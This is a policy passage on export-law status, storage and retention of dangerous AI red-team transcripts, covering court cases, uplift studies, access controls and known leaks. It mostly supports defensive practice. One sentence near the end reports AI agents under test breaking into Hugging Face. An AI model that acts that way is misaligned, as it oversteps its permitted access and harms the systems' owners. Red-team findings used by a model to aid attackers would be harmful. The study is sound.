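| Public website | Counts | Counts only if it fits a listed channel, such as a library |
| Manuscript sent to a journal | Counts, if the author means to publish it | Not on the list |
| Where fundamental research can take place | Any kind of organisation | Accredited US universities |
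| Results that researchers decide to hold back | Controlled if they meet the definition of technology | Outside the exclusion |

The last row creates a problem for careful testers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes the results of fundamental research only if the researchers intend to publish them. Once they decide to keep technology restricted, it becomes subject to the EAR. For example, a university group might test a model, planning to publish everything, and get an answer like the one in transcript B. The group can show that answer to a foreign student while it still plans to publish, but it may need a licence to do so once it decides the answer is too dangerous to publish.

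Voluntarily submitting the research to the government for review before publication helps a little. The EAR treat the results as intended for publication once the researchers release them in line with the review. This does not cover results the researchers hold back.

A company could apparently end EAR control over transcript B by posting it on a public website, after which anyone on the team could read it. This would be a very bad way to handle the document, because everyone else could read it too. BIS has already closed this route for files that a machine can use to make a gun, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. It could write a similar exception for pathogens but has not, and such an exception would raise the free-speech problems discussed below.

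Just Security argues that a model's answer cannot count as published simply because anyone can ask the model, since the model writes each reply for one recipient. That is clearly right for a helpful-only model, which the public cannot use. It is less obvious for a public model that gives much the same reply to everyone who asks, at least under the EAR, where the list of ways to publish is open-ended.

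### When somebody combines public facts

Transcript B is the difficult case, because every fact in it may be public while the guidance as a whole is not. The closest American court decision concerns Stagg, a New York law firm that specialises in export law. Stagg wanted to teach the public about the ITAR with examples from books in shops and libraries, and planned to combine and modify some of the examples. It feared prosecution because the State Department had written in 2013 that people could "seldom" combine public data for application to a defence article without creating a data set that was no longer public.

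In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that reading for "bare aggregation". Public information stays public when someone presents it alongside other public information or makes trivial changes, such as using a new typeface. Information sold in bookshops without official permission also counts as public. But if someone changes the technical content of data about a defence article, the result is no longer public and needs a licence.

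Models seldom just aggregate sources. When asked for a plan, a model will also choose between sources that disagree and supply a step that none of them mentions. A reviewer could therefore look for a public source for each claim in transcript B. Any claim with a source is already published. The remainder is the model's own contribution, perhaps a recommendation to use one source's method with another source's material, plus anything the experts corrected. The reviewer would then have to decide whether that remainder is specific enough to count as technology for making a listed agent.

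Sometimes nothing will remain, and the company can treat the transcript as published. The fictional transcript B contains guidance that none of its sources contains, so something does remain. The better reading is probably that this part is not published, although the facts around it are. A cautious company would treat the whole document as controlled, and could give the foreign testers a version with only the sourced facts. (The testers might not learn much from it, since the model's own contribution is what they were hired to judge.)

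The *Stagg* decision is of limited help to the team. It interprets the ITAR, while transcript B falls under the EAR, and courts in California do not have to follow the Second Circuit. The government also still maintained in court that combining public data can create controlled data if someone does it "for purposes of application to a defense article" and has the expertise to apply it. The judges did not decide whether that was right, because Stagg's purposes were educational, so the question remains open for transcript C.

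A red team has the expertise that Stagg lacked, and a question about a military agent concerns a defence article. So even if the model built transcript C entirely from library books, the company couldn't safely assume that the transcript was public. The leader could reply that her team is evaluating a model, not applying anything to a weapon. That's a decent argument because the government's own wording makes the purpose of the combination relevant, which is unusual in export law. But no court has accepted it.

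Transcript A, the textbook material, is the easiest to classify. The team should note which textbook it matches, because a match with a website alone might not make it public under the ITAR. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a country under embargo may require a licence for other reasons.

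### Fouchier, Roth and *The Progressive*

In three older disputes, somebody claimed that open knowledge protected him from government control.

EU law has exemptions similar to the American ones for information in the public domain and basic scientific research. In the Dutch dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, his side argued that both applied, because he had used published methods and the work was basic science. According to press reports of the 2013 judgment, the court rejected both arguments. It thought the research had a practical aim, and that he had made his own choices in applying known methods and reached a new result. The appeal court set that judgment aside, so it only shows how a court might reason, but the same reasoning would make transcript B new information.

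An American virologist with a similar paper would be in a stronger legal position today, because a manuscript sent to a journal counts as published under the EAR. A company's red team could not use that rule for a transcript it intends to keep secret.

*United States v. Roth* is the closest case to the fictional team's situation because it involves showing data to foreign colleagues inside an American laboratory. John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer small drones with plasma (electrically charged gas). He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to data or equipment from the project. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's 2011 opinion, he told the university's export control officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain. She concluded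 that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on a trip to China, but he took some anyway.

A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 illegal exports. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. His case ended when the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, according to the Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

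The appeal judges did not rule on whether the subject was public, but the case still shows that this claim may be a weak defense. Roth had published on plasma technology himself, yet data from a particular project can still be new and controlled. He also argued that, at that stage, the team was only going to test the devices on a commercial aircraft. The judges answered that the controls apply to every stage of a military project. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a transcript is uncontrolled because it covers only an early step.

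Roth's intention to publish did not protect him either. *Government's Trial Brief*, by the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, listed a nearly finished paper that Roth had written with the Chinese student. The State Department had certified the paper as technical data because it included results from the student's weekly reports. The EAR's rule on manuscripts did not apply because the project fell under the ITAR.

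Unlike the leader of the fictional team, Roth had a contract that restricted the data in writing, and several people had warned him. The jury had to find that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The trial judge told jurors that a person who believed in good faith that the conduct was lawful did not act wilfully. So a leader who checks her transcripts honestly and gets the answer wrong has a good defence to a criminal charge, though the company could still face a civil penalty.

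In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the case over Howard Morland's magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, the government claimed the power to suppress information that began in the public domain if someone had combined it into something that would do immediate and irreparable harm to the country. That argument fits transcript B almost exactly. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a guide to building a bomb at home. But he found that it contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, so his order did not depend only on the argument about combining facts.

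The case supports controlling biological text less strongly than it first appears to, because biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

### Free speech

American courts are deeply suspicious of *prior restraints*, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech or publication before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. *Progressive* is a rare case in which a court did block publication.

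Government lawyers have also questioned requiring export licences for publication. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the ITAR were unconstitutional in requiring scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptography they had developed privately. The courts in *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State* avoided deciding how far that concern extends today. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York concluded that the firm had never faced a prior restraint, because the ITAR did not cover what it wanted to publish.

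Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think that the First Amendment may protect model outputs to some degree. A company that publishes a transcript may not need that argument, because the decision to publish is its own speech, much as a newspaper speaks when it prints a leaked memo that somebody else wrote.

But the constitutional argument is weaker for the fictional team, because it wants to show transcripts B and C privately to a few foreign colleagues rather than publish them. The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, upheld the ITAR's controls on technical data against a free-speech challenge in *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), a case about an engineer who tried to send naval technology to China.

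An older decision by the same court may help the team more. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the judges read an earlier export statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. Under that reading, an exporter of information with both peaceful and military uses broke the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. A leader who sends such information to a safety institute has no reason to think the institute intends that use. The decision probably would not help with transcript C, given its military subject, and relying on a 1978 decision without a lawyer's advice would be unwise.

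Free speech therefore protects testers more when they want to release a dangerous transcript to everyone than when they want to show it to one trusted expert, which is the opposite of what people worried about information hazards would want.

### Do models produce controlled information in practice?

The Law Reform Institute's test is the most direct evidence on whether a transcript like C is likely to occur. The institute's researchers and their ITAR expert asked public models from four leading US developers about several categories on the Munitions List. They report in Just Security that every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

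The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. A determined attacker, or an expert red team with a helpful-only model, would probably get more. The result is therefore more likely to understate what models can produce than one obtained with elaborate tricks.

The test has serious limits, though, and the researchers acknowledge some of them. They call it a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The researchers also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get round the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned biology or chemistry. That matters because a model that can provide details of military hardware may not be able to provide anything useful about pathogens.

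"Would probably count" is also an expert's opinion, not an official decision. The article does not describe how the researchers ruled out public sources. This is the hardest part of the judgement because it means searching everywhere and finding nothing, while a single library book is enough to show that something is published.

The test is good evidence that ordinary use of ordinary models can raise the legal problem, but not that it often does, or that transcripts from biological testing usually contain controlled information.

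### Do the answers help anyone?

Uplift studies provide further evidence on whether models add to what people can already find on the internet, but they measure what people achieve, not whether a model's answer has already been published.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) describes an exercise in which small teams spent seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts graded the plans for biological and operational feasibility. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups, and none of the plans was good enough to work. The exercise used 2023 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic later found a substantial difference in written plans in a trial with Claude Opus 4.

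The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge that people seldom write down. It contains 322 questions, many of which include images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists answered questions matched to their specialities and could use the internet, yet they averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

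That result counts against the idea that models only repeat what anyone could easily look up, since the experts had access to the same internet. But the answers may still have been published, perhaps in an obscure paper that was in the model's training data and that the experts didn't find. The law would treat such an answer as public, even though most people would be unlikely to find it.

A high score also doesn't show that a model can enable a beginner to do a virologist's work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI models. Everyone could use the internet. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group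 without it.

Those percentages represent four and five people, and a difference of one person is not evidence either way. So few participants finished that a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The separate tasks are slightly more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, but no difference was statistically significant. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

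The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for beginners. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, and no evidence about people who already have laboratory training. Such people might gain more from a model because they can carry out its advice and notice when it is wrong.

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 bear on that second group. The biologists' median score was 2, which means information that saves an expert meaningful time. This suggests that the model offers more than a textbook does, at least to someone who knows what to ask. However, the biologists were judging text, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and nobody tested whether the time saved led to success in a laboratory. The results are newer than the trial by Hong and colleagues but are weaker evidence of what people can do. No published laboratory trial has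 yet tested beginners with 2026 models.

### Published and useful are different tests

Anthropic's scale almost matches export law at its lowest score. An answer that only repeats a textbook scores 0, and most such answers are published in the legal sense. Above 0, the scale and the law diverge. An answer that saves an expert two weeks of reading might score 2 even if every sentence in it has a public source. After *Stagg*, a lawyer could reasonably call that answer public as long as the model only gathered the material.

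A model may also describe a method that nobody has published because the method doesn't work. Following it would only waste an attacker's time, but a company might treat the answer as controlled until an expert identified the mistake.

The leader should therefore ask for two separate judgements on each transcript. A reviewer who knows export law decides which parts have a public source, and a scientist grades how much the transcript would help an attacker. The leader may break the law if she treats a low grade from the scientist as proof that she needs no licence. Even if the reviewer finds that everything is public, leaving the file on an open drive may give an attacker a guide that would have taken him months to assemble.

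A letter from BIS may not settle the legal question, because under the EAR a company cannot rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the rules. BIS would do better to publish a rule or general guidance on when a combination of public facts stays public, with harmless worked examples. A company could also ask the State Department to rule on a transcript about old, well-understood military equipment, to find out how officials treat the model's additions. A court might eventually rule on the question *Stagg* left open, but only if someone is prosecuted or sues.

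The most useful evidence on the practical question would be another, much larger laboratory trial with current models. If about 6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. They could use fewer participants by giving them more time, so that more finish, or by measuring progress through each task. They should also include participants with some laboratory training.

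A company could run a smaller experiment to measure how much its model adds to the public record. It could give one group a harmless proxy task, a search engine and a week, and give another group the model as well. If the first group produces an equally good guide in about the same time, the model mostly adds convenience. Running the same experiment on the subject of transcript B would be more direct, but if the search group succeeded, the company would have a second dangerous guide to protect.

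## Can dangerous transcripts be stored and shared safely?

Transcript B is only a few pages of text. Anyone who can open it can photograph it, email it or read it aloud, which makes it harder to contain than a pathogen or a trained model. The company can't keep it from everyone, because the test is useful only if somebody reads the result and acts on it.

Each added reader of a transcript tends to mean another copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. If the company keeps seven copies for five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 30% (1 − 0.99^35), compared with about 5% for one copy. Real leaks are not independent, since one stolen password may open several copies, but keeping fewer copies for less time still greatly reduces the risk.

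### From the test to the archive

The model's answer first exists on the server that runs the model. A model with tools can send text out of that server. For instance, a model that searches the web while it answers sends pieces of the tester's question to a search company. The testing team can prevent this by running the test on isolated machines with no internet access and giving the model a stored collection of web pages instead. However, the model may do worse without the live web, so the test may understate the danger. The team should also turn off routine diagnostics, because crash reports and debugging logs often include whatever text a program was handling.

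Each new transcript needs a hazard label. Nobody knows how dangerous a transcript is before it has been reviewed, so the safest default is to give it the strictest label until then. The label itself can also leak information, because a thief who finds a folder named after a pathogen and marked "3 out of 4" knows which file to take. A neutral code avoids this, as long as the team stores the key to the codes somewhere else.

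The company should give access to named people instead of departments. If the whole safety department has access, everyone who joins it later gets access too. A hardware key, a small device needed to log in, stops a thief who has stolen only a password.

Encryption protects the file if someone steals a disk or intercepts a message, but not if the thief also finds the key. For the archive, the company can split the key between two people so that neither can open a transcript alone. That would be too slow for graders who open files all day.

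Logs show who opened which file and when. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends signing logs cryptographically, so that nobody can edit them undetected, and using software to flag unusual behaviour, such as a suspicious download in the week before someone leaves a job. Such software has a fair chance of catching the fictional chemist who copies transcripts to a private drive, and it doesn't need to read the transcripts. It will raise false alarms until it has learned what normal work looks like.

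They also suggest planting decoys, which are fake files that no legitimate task requires, so opening one is a warning sign. A red team could plant a false transcript with enough mistakes to make it useless.

Logging can also add to the danger. Just Security recommends that companies log their staff's interactions with internal models, but a log that includes the full text is a second archive of everything dangerous the models have written. The access log can instead record each file's code and a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

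### Graders, engineers and executives

Graders have to read the whole transcript. They may download it to work at home, or paste a paragraph into another company's chatbot to check a fact, which gives that company a copy. A *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system in which approved people work on sensitive data without taking it away, prevents most of this. Health researchers in England use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records. In some of these systems, staff check everything that leaves, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues suggest that staff could release only statistics or summaries that nobody could act on. A grader would open transcript B inside the system and type in a score, and only the score would leave.

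This doesn't stop a grader from photographing the screen. Export law still applies, because a British tester who reads transcript B on a screen in London has received it.

The engineers who build safeguards need to know what to block. If they have the full transcript, parts of it are likely to end up in bug reports, chat messages and shared code. Most of them can work from a list of warning signs, like the one the US nuclear agency wrote for Anthropic, or from harmless imitations of the transcript. One or two engineers may need to read the original, and they can do so where the graders do.

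Executives usually need only a one-page summary with the experts' grades and a recommended response to make a decision. The summary can leave out the same details as a public report, which matters because executives' copies can leak through forwarded slides or an AI tool that takes notes during the meeting. A second scientist should read the summary before it leaves the secure system, because its author may no longer notice which details are revealing.

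### Training data, contractors and cloud staff

AI companies train new models on large collections of conversations, and a red team's conversations could end up among them by accident. Models sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training data word for word, so a future customer might get part of transcript B with the right prompt. The company should keep the archive out of any storage that its training systems read. It can also put a unique string of characters in every file and search for that string before training, as the makers of some public test sets do. The search will miss a paragraph that someone copied without the string.

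Text is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. The company can retrain the model from an earlier version, which may be very expensive, or try *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to lower one model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 76.3% to 30.9%, when guessing would get 25%. But their method also damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, and it did not stop people from teaching an open model the hazardous material again. The result is also weak evidence that a company could remove one document, because they were trying to remove a whole subject.

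Contractors can cause leaks through settings that nobody at the company has checked. Anthropic left filters off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. A company that only needs a contractor to store transcripts can send encrypted files and keep the keys. If the contractor has to read or sort the transcripts, the company should approve each reader by name, as it does for its own staff.

Cloud support staff are easy to forget because they are not part of the project. Many cloud services encrypt stored files but hold the keys themselves, which protects the files from someone who steals a disk but not necessarily from the provider's own engineers. The company using the service can hold the keys instead, but the server still needs readable text while the model is running. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to hide a running program's data even from system administrators.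 Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues warn that it adds cost and complexity, and that it may be impossible to keep data hidden throughout a research project. Some cloud companies offer services that only US persons administer, which deals with the export problem but doesn't stop an administrator from stealing files.

### Technology control plans

The company can put these arrangements in a technology control plan, which Just Security recommends for AI companies' internal models. BIS lists such a plan among the documents for a deemed export licence application. BIS says in its FAQ that it looks for management commitment and physical security, among other things. US industrial security rules require such plans from some contractors under foreign ownership or influence, according to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan* page.

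Michigan State University requires researchers to explain in their plans how they will mark and store controlled technology, where they will discuss it, and how they will return or destroy it when the project ends. The University of Pittsburgh may confine a project to locked laboratory areas that outsiders can't see into. UMass Amherst does not let researchers start until it has approved the plan, the plan is in effect, and everyone on the project has completed training.

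That last rule is harder for a red team to follow than for a university, which usually knows which controlled technology it is about to receive. The team does not know what the model will write, so it has to plan by subject instead of by document, and treat every answer on those subjects as controlled until a reviewer clears it.

For the fictional team, the plan might say:

- The leader runs the sensitive tests in a locked room without phones, on computers that can't print or copy files to private drives.
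- A list names every reader, with all the citizenships each person has held. The virologist and the chemist can read transcript A now, but B and C only once the company has any permission it needs.
- The contractor stores encrypted files and never holds the keys.
- The British tester reads through a secure remote system after the company has checked whether she needs a licence, and her institute agrees in writing on what it may keep.
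- One named manager approves each deletion and checks that the law allows it.

The leader should limit access by what each person's job requires as well as by nationality, because a plan that satisfies only export law would still let an American in the marketing department open transcript B.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed sorting biological data into *Biosecurity Data Levels*. The longer paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sets out five levels and the controls for each. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories.

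| Level | Data covered | Access | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic and protein data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed | Audit logs, limits on how much a user can download |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
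| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses | Trusted research environments, more sophisticated decoys |
| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening | Facial recognition, records of where the data came from |

The proposal assumes that data about dangerous viruses helps AI models to design them, and some early evidence supports this. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of the training. Some of the proposal's authors then trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about them improved. The proposal describes its examples as preliminary and notes that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone.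 If those predictions become good enough, the framework would need revision.

The levels are for newly created pathogen data, not transcripts. Taken literally, they would put transcript B at level 0, because none of the higher levels lists written guidance. Levels 1 to 4 also concern viruses, so a guide to a bacterial or chemical weapon would be at level 0 too. A company therefore can't protect its transcripts by adopting the scheme as it stands.

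Rules for storing and sharing transcripts can borrow the idea of matching stricter controls to greater hazards, but some of the controls don't suit short documents. Download limits help protect a huge dataset, but not a four-page transcript. A hidden mark may disappear if someone retypes the document.

The paper's governance proposals would probably transfer better. Under them, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would cover both private and government-funded laboratories. A company could apply the same principle of independence by having someone outside the test team set the hazard labels, since the team may be tempted to choose whichever label makes its work easier.

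The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that the levels could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. This is much less of a worry for transcripts, because doctors in an epidemic will rarely need a red team's files. Restricting access to transcripts mostly inconveniences the people who test and repair models.

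### How the WMDP benchmark filtered its questions

Unlike the fictional team, Li and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to use their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). As first released, it had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop.

The team tried to avoid dangerous content from the start by writing questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. Experts then flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with the EAR and the ITAR.

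The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that a filtered set can substitute for a dangerous one, at least for multiple-choice questions and models of that period. Someone still has to keep the 122 private questions secure.

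Filtering has to happen before release because nobody can recall a public file. The original set had 1,520 biology questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, used a version with 1,273. Whatever the reason for the difference, people who downloaded the original still have the 247 questions missing from the smaller version.

The same method would work well for a red team's harmless proxy questions but not for transcript B, because removing everything dangerous would also remove what the graders need to assess.

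### How *Science* put dangerous material under tiered access

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* about the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They had used AI protein-design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins, including ricin, that the screening missed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months on ways to find and fix the weakness, and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

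*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers then arranged for a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive data and code. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that IBBIS decides who has a legitimate need to know.

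An applicant gives a name, an institution and an intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign agreements that include promises not to disclose what they receive. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system permanently. Under the arrangement, material can be released once the danger has passed, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

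An AI company could use a similar arrangement to let outsiders check an alarming claim about its model. The lowest tier might contain the experts' grades and a general description of the test, and the highest might contain transcript B. Because the company would no longer choose its own reviewers, a favourable review should be more convincing. But the committee would have to be strict, because every approval adds a reader who could break their signed promise.

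Tiered access would also leave the export problem unsolved, because the non-disclosure agreements would keep the material from counting as published under the EAR. IBBIS is based in Geneva, so a US company that deposited a controlled transcript there would be exporting it. Neither fact rules out the arrangement, but the company should settle the licensing question before it sends anything.

### When to delete a transcript

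People worried about information hazards want the company to delete transcript B as soon as the test has served its purpose. Export lawyers may tell it to wait. The usual retention periods are long:

| Reason to keep records | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | Records of exports and other covered transactions, including notes and correspondence | Five years after the latest export, known re-export or end of the transaction |
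| ITAR | Records of controlled transactions, including licences | Five years after the licence expires, or after the transaction if it needed no licence |
| US sanctions rules | Records of transactions that those rules cover | Generally ten years |
| Lawsuit or investigation | Anything relevant | Until the matter ends or the court or agency allows deletion |

The EAR periods come from BIS's *Part 762*, and the ITAR and sanctions periods come from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV). A single permission can require a company to keep records for longer than the periods in the table. If the company shares transcript C at the start of a four-year ITAR licence, it may have to keep the record for nine years, four during the licence and five after it ends. The University of Pittsburgh likewise counts its five years from the end of the control plan or the licence, whichever is later.

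It is less clear whether the company has to keep the transcript itself or only a record of what happened to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records by registrants* (2010) requires companies registered under the ITAR to keep records *concerning* technical data, and a good log might meet that requirement. The EAR rule covers notes, correspondence and other records about an export. An email with transcript B attached looks like correspondence, so deleting the attachment would be risky. A log with a hash can prove that a surviving file is the original, but an official can't use the log to judge whether the text was controlled.

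As long as only Americans in the United States have read transcript B, nobody has exported it, and the EAR probably don't require the company to keep it. Once the leader shows it to the chemist, the company must keep it for five years, and a later re-export that the leader knows about can restart that period. This gives the leader another reason to decide who needs to read the transcript before she shares it.

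Once BIS or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the company also cannot delete it without the agency's written permission, however old the record is. Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so a manager who discovers an unlicensed disclosure must not delete anything from the archive before calling a lawyer.

Unrelated lawsuits can also force a company to keep dangerous transcripts. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* was suing it over copyright. The general obligation lasted until that September. A company can ask a court to treat its dangerous files differently, which is easier if it already stores them separately from ordinary conversations.

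Audits and future testing are weaker reasons to keep transcripts. An auditor can read a transcript before the company deletes it and sign a statement of what it showed. The team can usually compare the next model with this one by keeping only the questions and grades. Without the answers, it can't regrade them if its experts later change their standards. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than keeping every dangerous answer indefinitely.

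For transcript B, a reasonable compromise is to delete the working copies within weeks and, if the law requires it, keep one encrypted copy offline. The company should get written advice before relying on a detailed log alone, unless the export agencies say that a log is enough.

Deleting a transcript often leaves copies in backups. If the company has encrypted all its copies with the same key, it can make them unreadable at once by destroying that key. Destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that a grader has saved without encryption or one that the British institute holds under its own record-keeping duties.

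### What known breaches show

Companies publish more about how they protect their models than about how they protect transcripts. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Those limits make sense for a large model's weights, which are enormous files, but a transcript is so small that stealing it would barely add to the outgoing data. Good security for weights is therefore only partial evidence of good security for transcripts.

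Several known breaches had ordinary causes. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and read employees' discussions about the company's technology. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. That June, *Business Insider* reported that the contractor Scale AI had kept confidential material about its clients' projects in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. According to the evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

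These cases show that staff discussions, logs and contractors' documents can all leak, though none shows that a company has lost a weapons transcript. A careless team would leave pieces of transcript B in all three. The cases also suggest that a company should keep its archive on a separate network from the models it tests.

No theft or accidental release of a red team's biological or chemical transcripts appears to have been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would try not to leave traces, and a company that noticed a breach might have no duty to tell the public. Most US breach notification laws cover personal information, and a guide to a pathogen may contain none.

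The lack of reported leaks is more reassuring if most leaks would become public. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a leak has already happened. If she thinks only one leak in five would become public, the lack of reports should lower her estimate to about 8%. If she thinks nine in ten would, her estimate should fall to about 1%. One in five seems more realistic, so the lack of reports should not change anyone's estimate much.

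Companies could produce better evidence themselves. A company could write a harmless fake transcript, store it exactly as it stores real ones, and pay a skilled outside team to try to steal it. After fixing any weaknesses the team exploited, it could publish how far the team got and how long the company took to notice.
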